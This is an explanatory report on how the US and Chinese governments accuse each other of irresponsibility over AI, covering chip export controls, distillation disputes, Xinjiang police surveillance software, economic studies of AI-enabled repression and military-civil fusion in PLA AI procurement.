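# How the United States and China accuse each other of irresponsibility over AI

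## What each government accuses the other of

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government argues in public that nobody should trust the other with it. American officials say that Beijing uses AI to watch and repress its own people, passes civilian technology to its armed forces and lets its companies copy American systems. Chinese officials say that Washington hoards the technology, uses security as a pretext for economic pressure and gives machines too much control in war. Each government claims to be a responsible AI power, meaning a state that others can trust to develop and use advanced AI. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, but the accusations have continued.

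A few technical terms come up in nearly every exchange. An AI chip is a processor designed to do the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually so that it mimics a larger and more capable one, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) explains. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains the weaker model to give similar ones. Researchers do this routinely, but it becomes contentious when the stronger model's owner forbids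 it.

In American documents from the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration often writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Elsewhere the term means a machine far more capable than any human, but the administration also uses it for ordinary AI chips and servers. When reporters asked about the new term in September, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China respects the American choice, according to People's Daily's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

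### The accusations in December 2026

Washington has four standing accusations against Beijing, and Beijing has five against Washington.

| Accusation | Conduct it points to | Who usually voices it | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington:** surveillance and repression | Police use of cameras, face recognition and data systems against dissidents and minorities, above all Uyghurs in Xinjiang | White House, State, Commerce | This is lawful policing and an internal affair |
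| **Washington:** military-civil fusion | A state policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian firms, universities and the armed forces | Commerce, State | Other powers, the US included, also draw on civilian technology for defence |
| **Washington:** copying by distillation | Mass querying of American models, through disguised accounts, to train Chinese ones | White House, security agencies | Distillation is a neutral technique that American firms use too |
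| **Washington:** unsafe or censored models | Models with weak safeguards, or with answers that follow the Communist Party's line | White House, Commerce | The accusation is groundless and politicises technology |
| **Beijing:** export controls | Licence rules that keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from Chinese buyers | Commerce and foreign ministries | The rules protect US security and leave legitimate trade alone |
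| **Beijing:** hegemony | Use of American power to keep other countries subordinate in technology | Commerce, foreign and defence ministries | Other countries gain from American technology and leadership |
| **Beijing:** unilateralism | Action outside, or against, the United Nations and other shared bodies | Foreign ministry | International bodies should not control AI |
| **Beijing:** overstretching national security | Use of security as a pretext for economic restrictions | Foreign and commerce ministries | The threat is real, because civilian technology reaches the Chinese military |
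| **Beijing:** military use of AI | Unrestricted use by the armed forces, reportedly including operations against Venezuela and Iran | Defence ministry | The use is lawful, and people take part in the decisions |

The accusations overlap, and a single American act can prompt most of Beijing's. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power that they may not buy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's measures include licence requirements for data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry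 spokesperson, responded that the US had overstretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and interfered in trade between China and other countries. According to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), he called the result "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying American law outside America.

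Washington's accusations also overlap. When the White House complained of copying in April 2026, it added that copied models can lose the guardrails that keep their outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This links copying through distillation to unsafe and censored models. The spread of distillation could also weaken the chip restrictions, because Chinese developers can draw on capabilities that their American rivals built, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. Officials who support the restrictions therefore have reason to see copying as a way around them, while officials in Beijing who think the restrictions exist to hold China back have as much reason to see the complaint about copying as another attempt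 to do so.

Beijing usually answers accusations of copying with a defence and a counter-accusation. The defence is that distillation is common practice and that Chinese models owe their strength to Chinese research. In July 2026 the commerce ministry made the counter-accusation that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models, as China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reports. Critics call this whataboutism, which means answering an accusation by pointing to similar conduct by the accuser. The counter-accusation may show a double standard, but it leaves open whether the Chinese companies did what Washington says they did. It also matters a good deal whether the American firms were distilling open-weight models whose licences permit it.

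### Who speaks for each government

The White House, the State Department, the Commerce Department and the security agencies speak for the American government, and the White House sets its position. The White House made its complaint of April 2026 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes the memorandum's references to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and "jailbreaking techniques". A proxy account hides who is making a request, and jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model provides what its developer wants it to withhold. The State Department communicates accusations abroad through its embassies and human rights reports.

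Commerce can back its accusations with penalties. It writes the chip rules and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. When its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the earlier chip controls, it named "the PRC [People's Republic of China] Government's military-civil fusion strategy" as the threat. But Commerce does not always decide what it publishes. In announcing the rule of November 2026, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

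The security agencies make accusations less often but in more detail. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on what they called "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) since 2024, "likely with Chinese government" awareness. The headline attributes the stealing to China, but the agencies accused the companies and said the government probably knew, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

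Beijing speaks mostly through three ministries. The foreign ministry holds regular press briefings, so many Chinese accusations begin as answers to reporters' questions about recent US actions. The commerce ministry handles trade and company matters and can threaten retaliation. The defence ministry addresses military AI.

Chinese ministries can differ in tone even on the same day, so quoting only one can make Beijing look either conciliatory or belligerent. On September 9, 2026, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning responded to the distillation advisory by asking Washington to stop "making groundless accusations" and said the two countries should strengthen cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). The commerce ministry was much harsher. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,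 vows countermeasures* that its spokesperson called the advisory evidence of "technological hegemony" and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

Many others make similar accusations, which reflect the political climate but do not state a government's position. Members of Congress are the hardest to classify, because a statute would bind the administration, but a bill in committee binds nobody. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on April 22, 2026 to list and sanction those responsible for copying American models, and that the White House released the Kratsios memorandum the next day. Only the memorandum stated the position of the administration that negotiates with Beijing.

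American AI companies also accuse China. In February 2026, OpenAI told lawmakers that China should not advance "autocratic AI" by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", and Anthropic complained that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Both firms have a motive to complain because they compete with cheaper Chinese models, but the complaint may still be true, and the security agencies made much the same accusation seven months later. The Chinese government uses the same official platform to answer executives as it does to answer presidents. When Guo warned in September against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", he was replying to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global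 AI governance* (2026). The US government had not said what he was objecting to.

The *Global Times* poses the same problem on the Chinese side. It is a combative newspaper that belongs to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official organ, and foreign readers often assume it represents the state's position. Chen and Li's article in the newspaper mixes official and unofficial statements. "Technological hegemony" is the ministry's phrase, while "hegemonic bullying" comes from unnamed industry insiders. Liu Wei, a professor in Beijing, argues that Washington wants a justification for further sanctions, and the reporters themselves complain that the advisory offered no evidence.

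### Two meanings of "responsible"

The two governments disagree about the facts and about how to judge responsibility. Washington mostly judges how a political system uses AI on its own people and on its rivals. In January 2025 Alan Estevez, then the senior Commerce official for export controls, defended a new chip rule as "ensuring the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world", as BIS quotes him. Whether diffusion was responsible depended on who received the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued with the rule, warned of "countries of concern" that use AI for mass surveillance and cyberattacks. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). But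 in November 2026 the Commerce Department still justified its controls by what a hostile user might do with American technology.

Beijing mostly judges a state's conduct on AI by whether it shares the technology and works through the United Nations. "AI should not be owned by major countries," Mao Ning said in June 2026. As proof of China's good conduct, she listed its Global AI Governance Initiative, its annual World AI Conference and its plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). All three concern relations between states rather than domestic matters such as how Chinese police may use cameras. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reports a speech in which Dong Jun, the defence minister, likewise urged major powers to shoulder their responsibilities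 and said that narrowing development gaps was central to improving security.

Each government judges responsibility by a standard that suits it. Beijing emphasizes sharing, and the United States would give up the most by sharing because it leads in AI chips. Washington raises questions about surveillance, from which a one-party state has the most to lose. The two governments can therefore judge the same act in opposite ways. Washington considers it responsible to refuse to sell a chip, while Beijing calls the refusal selfish. Releasing a powerful open-weight model is generous by Beijing's standard, but an American official may ask who will use it and against whom.

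On military AI, Beijing adopts the American standard and judges the United States by what it does to people and rivals. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and to the use of AI against other countries' sovereignty, as China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*, which gave the accusation a concrete basis. Even on this subject, Jiang ended by saying that countries should settle the rules at the United Nations.

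### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation also causes confusion, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers use "safety" to mean that a system does not cause harm by accident or escape control, and "security" to mean protection against attackers, spies and political threats. *Anquan* appears both in Beijing's complaint about overstretched national security and in the Chinese term for AI safety. When an American official proposes talks on AI safety, a Chinese counterpart may hear a subject wide enough to include data leaks, social stability and the chip restrictions. Similarly, an American may take a Chinese call to balance "development and security" as a remark about espionage or policing when the speaker also has faulty models in mind. "Development and security" is a stock phrase that appears as a heading in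 People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026).

Chinese speakers can be precise about which danger they mean. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* carries Jiang's statement in Chinese and English. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in the phrase for "territorial security", but uses *shikong*, literally "loss of control", for the danger of runaway technology. It also refers to absolute military *baquan*, a word Beijing elsewhere translates as "hegemony". The English version in *China Daily* uses "dominance" instead, so a reader who searched it for "hegemony" would miss this accusation.

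### Three audiences

When either government accuses the other, it is also addressing its own public and third countries, and the same accusation can affect each audience differently. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, told *People's Daily* that American talk of a Chinese AI threat stirs up public feeling in the United States, provides a justification for containment and rallies allies. Li was criticizing only Washington, but the description fits Beijing about as well.

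An accusation often carries a warning to the rival. The commerce ministry's promise of countermeasures was conditional on American action, so it makes sense only as a message to Washington. At home, accusations are meant to reassure or alarm. Mao's insistence on Chinese self-reliance flatters a domestic public. So did Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark, quoted by Chen and Li, that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", which he made at an event of the American outlet Breitbart in September 2026. That remark left out part of American policy. In November, after Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

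Third countries hear from both governments. In its November 2026 chip rule, the United States told Malaysia, Brazil and the other countries on its list that American technology remained open to them for "legitimate commercial purposes", but that chips on their soil might end up serving China. China told them that the United States was interfering in their trade. These countries have data centres to build, and many buy from both sides.

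## 2017 to 2021: Washington's case on surveillance and military-civil fusion

Washington's case against China as an AI power developed around the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the plan's three targets: China should keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. A group of researchers who follow Chinese technology policy translated the plan into English within two weeks, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

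Washington could draw on the plan for two accusations. One passage called for more military-civil fusion in AI. Another said AI would warn the authorities of threats to public order and help them keep "social stability", a phrase that in Party usage covers political control. At first, though, the 2030 target drew most of the attention.

Specialists reacted calmly to that target. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called it "attention-grabbing" but noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described the private boom around the plan, including advertisements in the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI. These analysts thought the government was catching up with the industry. Many officials in Washington thought it was directing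 the industry, which would mean that any Chinese AI company might be working for the state. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, warned in its final report of March 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

China and the United States both wanted to lead in AI, and in February 2019 Trump signed an order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Since that ambition was not an offence in itself, Washington could present China as irresponsible only by showing how Beijing used the technology, and its strongest evidence came from Xinjiang.

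### The Xinjiang police app

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities there began detaining people en masse in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number in "political education" camps at up to one million, according to *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 report by the New York advocacy group Human Rights Watch. The group had obtained part of the software used to police the region.

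Police in Xinjiang use a central system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about residents and picks out people for officers to check. Officers send it information and receive orders from it through a phone app. Human Rights Watch got a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take it apart and work out how it functioned. The investigators rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code behind others. From the app, they could see what officers had to enter and what kinds of orders they received. But they saw very little of what the central system did in between, because they had no password and never connected to the police servers.

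An officer first chose from a menu the setting in which he was collecting information, such as a home visit, a street stop or a political education camp. He then entered details that the system linked to the person's national identity number, including height, blood type, political affiliation, religious status and activities abroad. For some settings he also had to say whether the person belonged to any of 36 "person types" of special interest to the police. The system collected other data automatically from checkpoints, street cameras (some with face recognition) and "wifi sniffers" that record the unique addresses of nearby phones. It also drew on electricity use, parcel deliveries and the identity cards that drivers must swipe to buy petrol.

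When something in these data departed from what the system treated as normal, it sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone.

| What triggered a check | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| A phone, vehicle or identity card dropped out of the data | Why. For a card, the possible answers included travel, hospital, criminal detention and political education |
| Somebody bought petrol for a car registered to another person | Why the driver and the owner differed |
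| A household used an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether it had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, or had tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| A person left the area of registered residence, or stayed abroad "too long" | Where the person went, why, and whom he or she knew there |
| A relative had a new phone number or had left the country | Details about the relative, and the person's own bank account, vehicle and internet tools |

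The officer then reported whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. When someone on a list passed through a checkpoint, officers could receive an alert to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest on the spot. The officers' app labelled 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that officials had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones came with it in the country where he lived, and she sent him the receipt to prove it. The authorities took him to a political education camp soon afterwards.

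The system relied less on artificial intelligence than the usual description, "AI-powered repression", implies. Human Rights Watch found that much of it appeared to run on simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the vehicle's registered owner. It could not determine whether the central system analysed the data in a more sophisticated way. Cameras at the edges of the system used AI in the stricter sense, to recognise faces and vehicles. The app also contained facial login code from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, but the code did not function and the company said it had no connection with the IJOP.

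The findings are still serious, because a crude rule can do great harm when the police can apply it to everybody's petrol purchases and detain people without a trial. The evidence that Xinjiang's police watched the whole population and treated lawful behaviour as grounds for suspicion is about as direct as evidence about a closed police system gets. But Human Rights Watch had to infer the link between a particular alert and a particular detention from source code and interviews with people who had left.

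### The Entity List decision of October 2019

On October 9, 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists 20 police bodies: the regional public security bureau, eighteen local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight organisations were companies, including much of China's AI industry at the time. Hikvision and Dahua led the world in surveillance cameras, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu built AI systems, and iFlytek made voice recognition software. The other two were Meiya Pico, which analyses data for forensic investigators, and a smaller firm called Yixin.

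Commerce said all 28 had taken part in abuses that included "high-technology surveillance against Uighurs, Kazakhs, and other members of Muslim minority groups". It said the police were "engaging in" conduct contrary to American foreign policy interests and the companies were "enabling" it. Commerce acted on foreign policy grounds, although the same regulation would also have allowed it to cite national security. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

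From then on, officials would by default refuse licences to export to the 28. They would consider a few categories case by case, including certain medical and protective goods.

The decision required much less proof than a court would require. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury votes by majority, and it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against American interests or may do so. The law requires "specific and articulable facts", but the notice gives none about any single company. It does not describe what Megvii did in Xinjiang, for example, and the one technical trace of Megvii's code that Human Rights Watch had found did not establish the company's role there. The eight companies also do not include China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiaries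 supplied the IJOP and developed its app. The government may well have had good evidence on each company, but the notice did not include it, which made the decision easier for Beijing to dismiss.

### What economists have measured

The Xinjiang findings describe one region under exceptional repression. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, uses data from the whole country to test the broader claim that AI helps the Chinese state control its people, and that this control in turn helps the Chinese AI industry. The paper combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from companies that make face recognition AI.

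Police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with and without it would be misleading. The economists therefore used the weather, because thunder or heavy rain can change the chance of a protest for reasons unrelated to police budgets. By isolating the unrest that weather helped to cause, they could test whether unrest itself led to more purchases.

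When local unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimates that rely on weather were larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

The researchers then tested whether the purchases reduced protest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets brought out fewer where the police had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by half where police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools. The last result matters because, if well-run local governments simply bought more technology and also had fewer protests, the hospital purchases should have shown the same pattern.

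The industry gained too. In the two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases of AI is stronger than the evidence that AI suppresses unrest. Weather is close to random, but the amount of AI a police force already owns is not, and the simplest estimate of how well AI suppresses unrest is only weakly significant. The counts of unrest come from news reports, which China censors, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. The economists also inferred the political motive for a contract from its timing, since none of the contracts included one. Beraja and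 colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

American officials also accused China of spreading this kind of surveillance abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, compiled from a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace list, company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States, with 215.

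Those totals are close, so China is not alone in equipping the world's police, but the two countries' customers differ. The average strong democracy in the sample had 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones, while the average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. After adjustment for how much each pair of countries traded in other advanced technologies, Chinese exports still tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports showed no political tilt. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of domestic unrest, but mature democracies did not.

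American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, which would make the United States look better in a count based on announcements. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without American exports and got much the same result. The study counts deals but provides little information about their size or how buyers used the equipment. Imports from China also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but a government that is becoming more repressive may both import the equipment and weaken institutions, so the imports may not have caused the decline. The data support the claim that Chinese suppliers serve repressive governments disproportionately, but not the claim, made by some in Washington, that China is deliberately exporting its political system.

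### Beijing's replies on surveillance

Beijing's main defence is counter-terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered real violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. A government paper of March 2019 claimed that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and officials said that their systems targeted terrorists "with precision". The app does little to support that claim. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one of the app's feedback forms, and most of the behaviour that led to a check, such as using the back door or a relative's phone, has no clear connection with violence. Chinese law also defines extremism broadly enough to cover an "abnormal" beard. The violence may explain why Beijing wanted more policing in Xinjiang, but it does not explain why the system collected data on everybody.

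After the Entity List decision, China's foreign ministry demanded that Washington withdraw it and stop interfering in the country's internal affairs. This response disputed outsiders' right to judge China but did not address the facts. It persuades the many governments that dislike outside scrutiny of their own police.

Chinese officials also point to the United States' own record, usually citing Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting huge amounts of telephone and internet data at home and abroad. This is whataboutism as a defence of Xinjiang, but it has some force against Washington's claim to be a responsible AI power, and more recent American practice has strengthened it. Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump* describes how American border officers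 combine face recognition, drones, phone scans and social media tracking, and how the Department of Homeland Security often certifies its own compliance with the rules and refuses outside oversight. Weaker oversight narrows the difference between the two countries, but an American can still sue the department or read about it in a newspaper, while Human Rights Watch could find no way for a resident of Xinjiang even to learn what data the IJOP held.

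The role of American suppliers in Chinese surveillance is the most awkward fact for Washington. Human Rights Watch reported that Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company, sold Xinjiang's police some of their DNA sequencers while the police were building a system to process samples from the whole population. DNA samples that a Yale geneticist shared with a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security helped the ministry to identify Uyghurs from their genes. In September 2025 the Associated Press, drawing on leaked emails and on corporate and government documents, reported that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state. It linked the system used in Xinjiang to IBM's police analysis software through a former Chinese partner of IBM. The companies generally answered that they had complied with export controls and other laws.

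That answer may be correct, and it is a criticism of the laws. Washington allowed much of this trade for years before it accused Chinese companies of enabling the same abuses. The Chinese police are still responsible for how they chose to use the equipment, but the sales undermine the view in Ross's statement that American technology naturally supports liberty until a foreign government misuses it.

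### How military-civil fusion works

The second accusation concerns the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Chinese leaders have tried to connect military and civilian industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Deng wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, and Xi also wants the civilian economy to strengthen the armed forces, partly by exposing sluggish state arms makers to competition.

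Chinese officials pursue military-civil fusion in several ways. They have opened more military purchasing to civilian bidders. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also mentions subsidies and tax incentives for technology companies that adapt their products for the military. Universities and state laboratories work with arms makers under formal agreements. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has such agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and its president praised the university's work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech. There are also industrial parks for military-civil fusion, including one in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district.

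The drone maker Sichuan Tengden, which McFaul and colleagues describe, went through most of these steps. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design the J-10 fighter, founded the company in 2016. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested large sums in it, and it signed cooperation agreements with defence organisations. It then sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

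### What Washington claimed in 2020

In 2020 the State Department described military-civil fusion as an aggressive national strategy of the Communist Party. It said Beijing was removing the barriers between civilian research and the arms industry, and acquiring foreign technology for its armed forces by any means, including theft. The department named AI as one of the main targets.

On May 29, 2020, Trump signed a proclamation that barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they had past or present ties to any Chinese institution that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Undergraduates were exempt. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The proclamation defined military-civil fusion as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology for military use, which was the part of the strategy that concerned Washington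 most. The definition would not cover other parts, such as funding for a drone company in Sichuan or a reform of military tendering.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on the Chinese military and technology, called the government's concerns "legitimate" but the administration's messaging "oft-hyperbolic" in a 2021 Defense One article summarising their study for the Center for a New American Security. They said that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. As an example of the exaggeration, they cited TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which the administration tried to ban partly as an "active" participant in military-civil fusion while producing scant evidence of harm to national security.

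They mainly object that Washington often spoke as though Beijing had already achieved the fusion it had announced it wanted. If every Chinese company and university already serves the PLA, a government can reasonably exclude all of them, but if only some do, it has to find out which. The China Project's *The myths and realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023), an interview with Kania, discussed how American analysts' perceptions of the policy had shaped the American response. But in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a commission of Congress that the policy was a "consequential component" of Beijing's effort to catch up with and surpass the United States.

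### The American comparison

Beijing called the visa cancellations political persecution and racial discrimination. It also replied that all major powers combine civilian and military technology, and that the United States did so first. The history supports Beijing on this. McFaul and colleagues note that Chinese policymakers studied American practice when they designed their own reforms, and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* makes the same point in its title. The internet grew out of research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI from Google and other companies to analyse drone video. The CSET researchers' term for the PLA's newer suppliers, "nontraditional vendors", comes from a Pentagon advisory board that was studying how to bring more such companies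 into American defence.

The two systems differ most in how freely a company can refuse to work with the state. Thousands of Google employees protested against Maven in 2018, and the company let its contract lapse. As the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic showed in 2026, an American company can refuse but may suffer serious consequences. A Chinese company that wanted to refuse would face a one-party state, with no independent courts or free press to appeal to, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. These are good reasons to think that Chinese companies have less choice, but they do not show how often the state forces a company to cooperate. In public, US officials have tended to treat the power to compel as proof of cooperation.

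### What the PLA's contracts show

For years both sides had few figures to support their arguments about the reach of military-civil fusion. McFaul and colleagues provided some by collecting 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for notices by keyword, used language models to sort the results, and checked part of the sorting by hand. The contracts they counted as AI-related ranged from autonomous vehicles and vision models to logistics systems and virtual reality.

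The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts and divided them into three groups.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | Fewer than the nontraditional vendors | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
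| Nontraditional vendors (companies that report no state ownership) | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors made up almost three-quarters of the 338 vendors and won the most contracts, but they received only about 26 percent of the known contract value. Most are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, the group behind Xinjiang's policing platform, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise.

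The most successful nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, one of the eight companies that Commerce had listed over Xinjiang. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among those who ultimately benefited from the new ownership. For CETC and iFlytek, at least, the accusations about surveillance and those about the military involve some of the same people.

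Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 and Tsinghua, one of China's leading universities, won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for testing drones. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks Chinese universities' defence ties, rated 14 only "medium" or "low" risk and did not list eight others. Officials who relied on such a list to decide on visas in 2020 would have missed some of the institutions that now work for the PLA, and would have turned away many students from listed universities who had never done military work.

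The study contains no classified contracts, so it almost certainly understates what the PLA buys. Many of the nontraditional vendors probably have informal or hidden ties to the state, which would make the civilian share look too large. The notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, a small fraction of China's military spending, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year.

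It is also unclear whether military-civil fusion caused what the researchers found. In *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a study for the Marine Corps University Press, the American officer Lee (2025) credits the policy with speeding up the PLA's modernisation. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious. China's civilian technology sector grew enormously in the same years, and its companies might have looked for military customers without any encouragement.

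In 2026 CSET followed the study with another on the PLA's requests for proposals, which tell companies what the military wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests for face and gait recognition, tools that recover deleted data, and software that produces and detects deepfakes. The requests are unusually explicit about sensitive projects, probably because the PLA wants to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. They do not show that the military received what it asked for. Private vendors have also won contracts to install DeepSeek's models in military systems. Because those models are open-weight, the contracts do not show that DeepSeek itself took part.

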